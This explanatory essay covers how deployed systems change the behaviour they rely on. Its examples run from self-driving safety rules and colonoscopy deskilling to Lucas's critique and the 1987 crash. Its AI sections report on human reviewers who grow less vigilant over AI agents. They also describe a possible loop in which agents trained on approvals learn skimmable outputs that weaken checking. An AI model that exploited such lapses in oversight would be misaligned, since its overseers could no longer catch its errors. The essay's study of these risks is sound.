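A fully automated car doesn't need an attentive driver, but its designers still have to make assumptions about everyone else on the road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, wrote down some of these assumptions in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called their model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

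Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is designed to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident. No rules can ensure that the car is never in one, because when it is boxed in on a motorway, the cars around it can hit it whatever it does. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into exact rules, such as keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and avoiding an accident where possible without causing another.

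For a car following another on a straight road, the safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the time the rear car needs to respond. During that time it may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking it assumes from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is how far the front car travels before it stops.

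The proof starts with the rear car at a safe distance. When the gap shrinks to d, the rear car still has just enough room to stop, even if the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. If the rear car then brakes as required, it either regains a safe distance or stops without a collision. The same reasoning applies each time the gap gets too small, so the rear car never hits the one in front.

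Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car responds in half a second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at no less than 5 m/s².

| Hardest braking assumed from the car in front | Its stopping distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 29 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 34 m |
| no limit | 0 m | 54 m |

If the rear car assumes that the car in front will brake at 8 m/s² at most, and that car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap between them may be five meters too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the proof then no longer holds and the cars might collide. They could avoid this by assuming that the car in front can stop instantly, but cars would then have to leave gaps so large that they would block traffic. They want regulators to choose the assumed braking values, because these determine what every driver may expect of others.

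*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check the part of RSS that concerns distance along the road. It also used the proof to derive monitors that measure whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes. Such monitors would be useful on real roads, because they can detect that drivers have started to behave differently even though the proof is still correct.

Some of these assumptions are safer than others. A car's tires and brakes limit how hard it can stop, so a designer who sets B at that limit is protected against any change in how people drive. An assumption about how often people cut in is less safe, because a car that always leaves 29 meters invites other drivers into the gap. Each time one cuts in, the car has to fall back and open another gap. If drivers learn that it always gives way, they may cut in more often.

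RSS handles such changes partly by assigning responsibility. If another driver cuts in recklessly and causes a crash, the automated car has still kept its guarantee. The rule about avoiding accidents limits this excuse, because the car must try to escape a danger that someone else created.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explain why testing can't replace assumptions about people. A simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one version of the software may be wrong about the next, because the new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their reaction. Test driving has the same limitation. They calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

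### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball has argued that pedestrians will take advantage of automated cars. At a crossing today, a pedestrian and a driver play a game of chicken in which each would like to go first. The pedestrian has far more to lose and can't be sure the driver will stop, so often waits. If everyone knows a car always yields, people can step out in front of it without fear. The car would then be slow on busy streets, which might make cities better for walking but would make the cars less attractive to passengers.

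Pedestrians who step out more readily in front of automated cars are showing risk compensation, even though they did not buy the safety device. A pedestrian steps out if the time saved outweighs the risk of being hit, and a car that is better at stopping reduces that risk. Stepping out more often does not necessarily mean that more people will be hit. If an automated car were ten times less likely than a human driver to hit someone who steps out, people would have to step out ten times as often to cancel the benefit.

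Someone who has seen these cars stop a hundred times may wrongly conclude that they always do, and step out too close to one. A car moving at 10 meters per second that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 15 meters to stop, so it can't stop in time for someone who steps out ten meters ahead. The car can keep its guarantee by driving more slowly wherever people might appear, but this makes stepping out even safer and delays its passengers further. An operator could instead restore some of the pedestrians' caution by making the car more assertive, so that they are less sure it will yield, but this would make the car less safe to step in front of.

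Millard-Ball's prediction comes from a model, and like Peltzman's it is more convincing about the direction of the change than about its size. To measure the size, researchers could film the same crossings for several years and compare how often people step out in front of driverless and ordinary cars. A count from the first few months would be of little use, because pedestrians have to recognize the cars and learn how they behave.

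### Why the offset is usually partial

The crash records show that changes in driver behavior did not cancel out the whole benefit of seat belts, while the small Munich trial found no clear benefit from antilock brakes. These results are compatible because antilock brakes, unlike seat belts, changed how the car handled.

Crash records diverge further from trial results as time passes. Vrolix recounts that when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply as people took extra care, then returned to their earlier levels within a year. A month-long trial would have made the switch look like a great success. Early studies of driver assistance may be misleading in the same way, because their participants were new to the systems and paying close attention.

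Peltzman's own model helps explain why drivers rarely offset the full benefit of safety equipment. Suppose that fear of death accounts for half of a driver's reason for care, and fear of repair bills, lost time and minor injuries accounts for the rest. A belt that halves the chance of dying in a crash then removes only a quarter of the reason for care. To cancel the belt's benefit, the driver would have to crash twice as often and pay for twice as many repairs. Traffic and speed limits also restrict how much faster anyone can drive, and drivers don't compensate for safety features they don't know about, such as a safer steering column.

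These limits are less reassuring when the person is part of the safety system. Reading a message while the car steers is harmless on almost every trip, so drivers don't get regular repair bills that would discourage it. And if a design is safe only because someone is watching, losing that person's attention can reduce safety by more than the device improved it. The insurance company's reviewers are more like the driver of a Level 2 car than someone wearing a seat belt, because the company relies on them to catch its AI system's mistakes.

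## How users and reviewers of AI systems change with use

The insurance company's 90% catch rate depends on three things that can change separately: reviewers' *willingness* to check carefully, their *ability* to find errors when they do, and the *time* they have for each case. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and finds 90% of errors, so a reviewer can check 48 cases in an eight-hour day. If the company sends 96 cases a day and the reviewer approves half without checking them, the catch rate falls to 45%, even though the reviewer's willingness and ability haven't changed.

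Doctors and programmers have now used AI long enough for researchers to look for these changes in practice. Few of the studies separate one of the three changes from the others.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search.

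Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who get used to AI assistance do worse without it. Four Polish centers introduced an AI system in late 2021, which then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each center while the doctors learned the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

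| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point drop on days without AI is larger than chance would easily produce, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors' rate was also lower with the AI on than before they had it, but that smaller difference could be due to chance.

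The study did not randomize patients between the two periods, and the centers' caseload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening program on 1 January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that a heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. The doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of examinations in the study, because the extra examinations replaced screening ones. But patients from the waiting list may have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture.

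The rate fell in all four centers, and furthest in the two where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the rate fell furthest in those two centers, but it doesn't easily explain why it fell in all four.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. They may, for example, have started waiting for the marker rather than searching. The study did not record how long the doctors spent searching, so its results can't distinguish a loss of ability from a drop in effort.

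Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result more favorably. In a letter, they suggest that doctors may watch each image less closely and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, which fits this idea, but the margin of error allows a change of almost half in either direction. Replying to this letter and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

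### Follow-up in Japan and the United States

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one Japanese center for three years after the center installed AI in half its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 colonoscopies in matched patients, half of them done with AI. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better, and the others stayed about the same.

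This study is some of the best evidence against a general loss of skill, but it was done at one center and excluded novices. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. The Japanese doctors kept working in rooms without AI, as the Polish doctors did on alternate days, so continued practice without AI doesn't alone explain why the results differ.

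The detection rate may also be the wrong measure. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the markers draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Alternatively, the patients may have differed despite the matching, since they weren't assigned to rooms at random.

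The Polish result also suggests that trials comparing the same doctors with and without AI can overstate its benefit. On the figures above, such a trial would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points with AI, from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the doctors had found adenomas more often before they used it. A trial can avoid this by assigning AI to whole hospitals, so that doctors in the control group never get used to it.

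The US Veterans Health Administration compared 42 facilities that received AI colonoscopy devices with 97 that did not, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The benefit of AI therefore can't come only from a decline among the doctors in the comparison group. But the trial did not measure how well doctors who had AI could perform without it, and its first author, Jason Dominitz, still regards deskilling as an open question.

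A hospital that promises a detection rate only for doctors using AI could keep its promise even if their unaided skill declined. The insurance company can't assume a similar decline would be harmless, because it needs its reviewers to find the errors its AI system makes.

A skill may take years to disappear. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told the magazine that more studies are needed to confirm that study's result and that deskilling has no established remedy.

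### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

AI *agents* are systems that use tools to act, for example by editing files or running programs. Their logs record in detail how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default required users to approve each action.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. If approval were the only form of supervision, this would look like a collapse. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does between messages from the user.)

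Anthropic attributes the pattern to a change in how users supervise the agent. A new user who approves every step in advance has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The experienced user's method may well be better, because a single command can look harmless even when the whole task is going in the wrong direction.

The logs are weaker evidence of vigilance than this account suggests. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. In the 91% of turns that an experienced user doesn't interrupt, the log looks the same whether or not the user is watching closely.

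Users can intervene less often without becoming less attentive if the system makes fewer errors. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These logs record what users choose to do, which is closest to a measure of their willingness to intervene, but they don't show the share of errors that users catch.

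### What happens after fifty permission prompts

To measure the catch rate, researchers have to plant errors and count how many of them people find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test. Users of the agent approved 97% of its requests for permission, but this figure alone doesn't show how well they caught dangerous requests, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in 100 were dangerous.

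The company had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers are unlikely to lose skill within a session, so the drop looks like a loss of attention or willingness.

The testers missed most of the commands from the start, so the decline in their catch rate increased the share that got through by only about a seventh, from 83% to 95%. A similar decline would matter far more to the insurance company, whose reviewers start with a much higher catch rate.

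The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and were not working on their own projects. People may be more careful with files they could lose. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. In August 2026 it made its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, the default for many users in place of the prompts.

Users approved plans less readily than single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented. Plans are easier to disagree with, since a user may reject one as a matter of taste, but the contrast suggests that people still engage when requests are infrequent and require a real decision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes between a developer's review of the code an agent produces and the same developer's review of the actions it takes while producing that code. A developer may do one carefully and the other by reflex,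 so a single figure for "human oversight" would hide the difference.

### Code reviewers with more to read

At many software companies, a programmer submits each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. AI lets programmers submit more changes, but their colleagues have no more time to review them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks code review at one company. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and by the end of the study AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The study found no sudden drop in quality, measured by how often developers later had to undo or repair changes.

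Part of the explanation may be that AI-written changes waited longer. They took about 20% more time than others to get from the first human review to final acceptance. When reviewers are short of time, the result can be delays before it is missed errors, as long as the company tolerates the delays. This company eventually began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them. The study mainly measures time, and its quality figures include only errors that somebody later noticed.

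*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closer to measuring willingness. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. Between the tenth of their reviews done with the least experience and the tenth done with the most, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The time to finish a review grew 3.5-fold, which the paper attributes to longer queues rather than closer reading.

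Approvals could also have risen because the agents got better. The paper argues against this because approvals rose with a reviewer's experience, not with the calendar date. The size of a typical change stayed the same, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. These comparisons make habituation plausible. But reviewers could also have learned which agents and tasks to trust, and telling that apart from carelessness would require a count of the bad changes they approved.

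Sometimes nobody reviews a change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects in which the amount of code from a typical regular contributor almost tripled between early 2024 and mid-2026. People were less likely to review AI-written pull requests than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came largely from a few people who submitted a lot of code. Among the highest-volume contributors, the review rate fell below 30%. This group included anyone who submitted enough code, with or without signs of AI, so volume may matter more than who or what wrote the code. Reviews may be missing because people lacked the time or because they were unwilling to do them.

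In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI for review, and found no support for the idea that using it eliminates problems with review volume. Interviews suggested that people turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review.

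### Whether agents push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these effects into a general argument that using an agent weakens the abilities a person needs to supervise it. They start from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

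The argument is that using agents reduces people's time, willingness and ability to review what the agents do. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, which uses up the available time. Repeated approval requests and fluent explanations make reviewers less willing to question them. People who hand over the work also get less practice at it, so their ability declines or never develops.

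Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on their approvals will favor confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful checking even less likely. This can happen without the developers intending it, whenever what users approve differs from what is correct.

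When an agent is trained on its reviewers' approvals, it is retrained on data it has influenced, as in performative prediction. The strength of this feedback depends on the loop gain, which is the size of each further drop in scrutiny relative to the drop that caused it. Suppose scrutiny falls by 10%, and training on the resulting approvals changes the agent enough to lower scrutiny by another 3%. The gain is then 0.3, and the total decline settles at 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14%. With a gain of 1 or more, scrutiny would keep falling until something else stopped it.

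None of the studies described here measured that gain. Measuring it would take one experiment on how approvals change the agent and another on how the changed agent affects its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new measurements, and it calls the loop "potential". Its evidence for the separate steps varies in quality. Research on inattention to automation goes back decades, while some of the evidence on agents is developers' own accounts of boredom and fatigue. The paper makes a good case that human oversight needs testing, but it doesn't establish that supervision generally gets worse with use.

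Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is easier than following an agent through many steps, and that agents are improving faster than people can learn to supervise them. These points suggest that adaptation will be hard, but they don't show that it will fail, and some people are already adapting well.

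### Reviewers who learn where to look

Reviewers can change how they check code when AI writes it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by how much time they spent on each, with 1 meaning the most time. Running the code or trying it out had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes and 4.91 for AI-written ones. This is a sensible way to check code that can look right even when it doesn't work.

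The ranking measures how people say they divide their effort, so it doesn't show whether they spend more time in total or find more errors. Passing tests can also make reviewers too confident in code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which developers who found an agent's unfamiliar code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people recover when an agent goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions and uses a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions and 4% of novices' ended in success that could be confirmed from the transcript. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

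These figures concern ability, but they compare different people rather than follow the same people as they learn. The comparison is also partly circular, because the model rated users as more expert if they asked for the right checks and corrected the agent, and users who do that are more likely to recover a failing session. But most of the difference in success was between novices and intermediate users, so a reviewer may not need to be a leading expert to be useful.

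People may also rely on a system less after seeing it fail. But if reviewers regain their trust, as the drivers in the Japanese simulator studies did, a single failure won't keep them careful for long.

Reviewers probably learn to check better when they can easily discover their mistakes. A programmer can run the code and often see within minutes if it fails. An insurance reviewer who approves a wrong payment may never hear about it, and so has much less chance to learn where the system fails. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* warns that supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

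## Case histories of institutions that reorganised around a model

An insurance company can change its reviewers' jobs as well as their habits, for example by giving them more cases or letting some payments go out unreviewed. Such decisions affect a whole organization or industry at once, so trials and usage logs rarely capture them. Most of the evidence comes from case histories, which can show that a mechanism occurs and trace its steps, but not how often it occurs, because people write about crashes and scandals and seldom about a model that changed nothing.

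### Why an estimate made under one policy fails under another

Economists faced this problem when governments began to choose policies with statistical models. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote the usual kind of model as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here y is the state of the economy, x includes government policy, ε represents random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as how much more firms invest when taxes fall. To compare two policies, an economist would change x and keep θ fixed.

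Lucas objected that θ summarizes people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore θ, so an estimate that is exactly right under the old policy can be wrong under the new one. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. A 10% credit would save a firm $10,000 on a $100,000 machine. Lucas used a cost of capital of 14% a year and assumed that a machine loses 15% of its value each year.

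- If firms expect the credit to be permanent, the $10,000 is worth $11,400 after a year. But the used machine then sells for $8,500 less, because its buyer could get the credit on a new one. The firm gains $2,900 from a year's use.
- If firms expect the credit to end after a year, the resale price doesn't fall, and the firm gains the full $11,400.

Firms delay purchases in years without an investment tax credit if they expect it to return. Lucas considered a credit that stays off for five years on average and then lasts for one. He calculated that switching it on would raise investment by about 4.5 times the amount forecast by someone who treated the credit as permanent. He expected this ratio to be somewhat lower in a model with more realistic assumptions about how quickly firms adjust.

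Forecasters regularly adjust their models to fit recent data, so a model may predict the next few months well and still be useless for comparing policies.

Lucas proposed describing a policy as a rule with parameters λ and estimating θ(λ), the way behavior varies with the rule. That requires a model of what people want and what constrains them, such as a model of a firm that compares the cost of buying now with the cost of buying next year. The function θ(λ) corresponds to the distribution map in performative prediction. Estimating it is feasible only if people understand the rule, so Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence".

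### Goodhart's law and the Bank of England

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, made a similar point at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *Goodhart's law* is that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006).

The pattern he had in mind was the relation between how much money people held and their incomes, prices and interest rates. The Bank's economists had hoped to use it to guide policy. In 1971 the Bank replaced direct limits on lending with a system that relied more on interest rates and competition between banks, a reform that Goodhart (2014) describes from the inside in *Competition and Credit Control*. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, by Hacche, reports that the Bank's equation for a broad measure of money underpredicted its growth in nine of the next ten quarters,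 eight of them by a statistically significant margin. Hacche's explanation was that the reform had led banks to compete for large deposits, which made holding money more attractive.

### Whether the deeper assumptions hold

Lucas's remedy assumes that people's preferences and constraints stay fixed even when their behavior changes, but preferences and constraints can change too. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2007) estimated a model of the US economy that let its supposedly fixed parameters drift over time. It found strong evidence that the parameters had changed, and those describing how firms and households set prices moved with inflation.

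Suppose a firm changes its prices whenever they are 5% out of line. It does so every two and a half years if inflation is 2%, and every six months if inflation is 10%. A model that assumes a fixed interval of two and a half years will fail when inflation rises. Assuming a fixed 5% threshold avoids this problem, at least until the firm buys software that makes price changes almost free. So when a model's parameters drift, economists may not yet have found the constraint that matters, but nobody can be sure that the next one they try will stay fixed.

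### Risk limits that make many banks sell at once

Banks use models to limit their risk. A common measure is *value-at-risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. Suppose a bank sets its limit at $20 million and owns $1 billion of shares, which lose more than 2% on only one day in 100. It is exactly at its limit. If the market becomes more volatile and that 2% figure rises to 2.5%, the bank must cut its holding to $800 million.

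This calculation assumes that the bank's own sales don't affect prices. That is reasonable for one bank selling $200 million of shares in a large market. But if 50 banks own the same shares and use the same limit, they sell $10 billion together. If those sales raise the figure from 2.5% to 2.75%, each bank has to sell another $73 million.

*The Emperor has no Clothes* (Danielsson, 2000) criticized value-at-risk because market data depend on how market participants behave. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) developed this argument and defined endogenous risk as risk from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. Standard risk models treat the market like a roulette wheel, which no bet can influence, whereas Danielsson and Shin compare it to poker, where the result depends on the other players. The roulette view does little harm in calm markets or when traders hold varied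 positions, but it fails in a crisis, when a bank most needs its risk limit to work.

*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) presents a later model in which actual risk is a fixed point of the function that turns perceived risk into actual risk. A bank's risk estimate is therefore correct only if the trading it causes makes the market exactly as risky as the estimate.

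### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many large investors used a strategy called *portfolio insurance*. They wanted the protection of a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. Options were available only for some assets and fairly short periods, so these investors imitated a put option by selling some of their shares whenever prices fell and buying when prices rose. The strategy works for a single investor as long as others will buy the shares at close to the current price.

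According to Danielsson and Shin, about $100 billion followed formal portfolio-insurance programs, roughly 3% of the market's value. From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. The programs called for about $12 billion of sales, but investors completed only about $4 billion. Many of them adjusted their holdings just once a day, at the opening, based on the previous day's closing prices. When trading began on Monday 19 October, about $8 billion of sales remained. Sellers so outnumbered buyers that much of the stock market stopped functioning, and traders turned to index futures, which sold at large discounts.

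The loop gain depends on how much selling the strategy requires when prices fall and how far that selling lowers prices. A 10% fall called for $12 billion of sales, or $1.2 billion for each percentage point. If each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.1%, the gain is 0.12 and an initial drop of 1% grows to 1.14%. If it lowers them by 0.5%, the gain is 0.6 and the same drop grows to 2.5%. Prices react more strongly when buyers are scarce, so the gain is highest during a crash. It also rises as more investors use the strategy. If they had used it for only $10 billion, the gain would have been a tenth as large.

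The Brady Commission, the official US inquiry, attributed the size and speed of the 1987 stock market crash to portfolio insurance and similar techniques. Formal portfolio insurance covered only three percent of the market, but Danielsson and Shin note that many other investors had informal rules for selling when prices fell. The evidence for the mechanism is unusually good because the programs specified the sales in advance. It is much harder to say how much smaller the crash would have been without them, since frightened investors also sell without following a program.

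A strategy's success can also increase the gain. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made large profits by betting that the prices of related assets would move closer together, and other funds and banks copied it. When some of them began to sell in the summer of 1998, prices moved against the rest, whose lenders demanded more money and forced them to sell too. The fund's past returns came from a market with fewer imitators, so they were a poor guide to its risk.

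Regulators can weaken the feedback by relaxing a rule that forces sales. British life insurers normally had to show that they would remain solvent if share prices fell by another 25%. The authorities suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the regulator weakened it when share prices fell again in 2002. This prevented some forced selling, but if regulators relax the test whenever it starts to constrain insurers, it offers little protection against one that really is close to failure.

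### Medical predictions that look worse when they help

Hospitals often use predictions to change what happens. If a model warns that a patient may die and the doctors save the patient, the warning looks like a mistake. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *prediction paradox*, in which predictions used to guide treatment change that treatment, which can invalidate the predictions.

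"Intelligible Models for HealthCare" describes a model that hospitals could have used to decide which pneumonia patients to treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because such patients had received intensive hospital care. Sending them home because of this prediction would have removed the care that made the prediction accurate. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a similar weakness. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers did not account for statins that people started during the study. Some people may have a low predicted risk only because similar people in the study later took statins.

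A prediction can also look accurate because acting on it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical center that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the center begins treating only those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit most go untreated and die sooner, as the model predicted.

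Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The table compares this center with another that used to give nobody radiotherapy and now gives it to the patients with poor forecasts. Its last two columns give the *AUC*, a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

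| Change in treatment | Survivors with fast-growing tumors, before | After | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From everyone to good forecasts only | 40 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| From nobody to poor forecasts only | 20 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The first center loses 20 more patients, and its model appears to improve because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. The second saves 20 patients, and its model appears to get worse. If both centers followed the rule "keep the model as long as it stays accurate", the first would keep a harmful model and the second would drop a useful one.

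Checking *calibration*, whether the forecast percentages match the results, would reveal that something had changed. For fast-growing tumors, the first center forecast 40% survival and observed 20%, while the second forecast 20% and observed 40%. But perfect calibration is not a good sign either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients for whom the change made no difference. Their proof covers a simple case with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike.

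There is stronger evidence that helpful predictions can seem to fail than that harmful ones can seem to succeed. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* cites research finding that TREWS, a hospital warning system, reduced deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. Van Amsterdam and colleagues rely on proofs and simulations to show that harmful predictions can seem to succeed. Their simulations produced harmful models whose accuracy rose, even without extreme treatment effects. Doctors use some scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, as in small cell lung cancer, but their paper doesn't show that those scores have harmed anyone.

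### Retraining on patients the model has saved

Retraining can turn a helpful model into a harmful one. After the second center starts to treat patients with fast-growing tumors, 40% of them survive. A model retrained on the new data will forecast 40% survival for these patients. If the center treats only patients with a forecast below 30%, it will stop treating them, and their survival will fall back to 20%.

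A 2023 simulation in *Annals of Internal Medicine* used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to test the effect of retraining predictive models. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023), the models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. I.M. Matters (2023) reports that after one round of retraining, the model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, its ability to identify patients who would not die. A new model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using one for kidney injury. The patient records were real, but the researchers simulated the effects of deployment, so the size of the loss depends on how they assumed doctors would respond.

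Van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome under each treatment separately, which applies Lucas's remedy to patients. A prediction of "20% without radiotherapy and 40% with it" remains correct whichever treatment the center chooses based on it, though it can become outdated for other reasons, such as improvements in radiotherapy. To estimate these figures, researchers need randomized trials or records of everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

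Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and comparing patients' outcomes, rather than measuring the model's accuracy.

### A software company that changed its approval process

An organization may respond to a model by changing its own rules. The software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, for example, began sending code changes through AI review and automatic approval.

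This was a decision about procedure, so even a perfect measurement of the reviewers' skill and attention would not have predicted it. If the company had argued in early 2025 that its software was safe because a colleague read every change, that assumption would have become false for every change the new process approved automatically. The AI system contributed to this by producing more code than the reviewers could handle.

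Since the study found no sudden drop in quality, the new process may be as safe as the old one, but the company would need a new argument to show it. One company's history also can't show how many others have done the same or how many hired more reviewers instead.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the kinds of responses institutions make to a deployed system are predictable even when the details are uncertain. For instance, when a company starts to screen job applicants with an algorithm, applicants may rewrite their resumes, recruiters may change their criteria, and the personnel department may reorganize its work around the tool. The paper's argument is mainly theoretical, and setting a response bound requires knowing how strongly an institution will respond as well as that it will.

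Developers can update an AI system within days, while organizations and laws take months or years to adapt. A company that tests its reviewers in the first month after deployment will therefore probably measure them under the old staffing levels and approval rules. If the company updates the system every few weeks, it may still be adjusting to one version when the next arrives.

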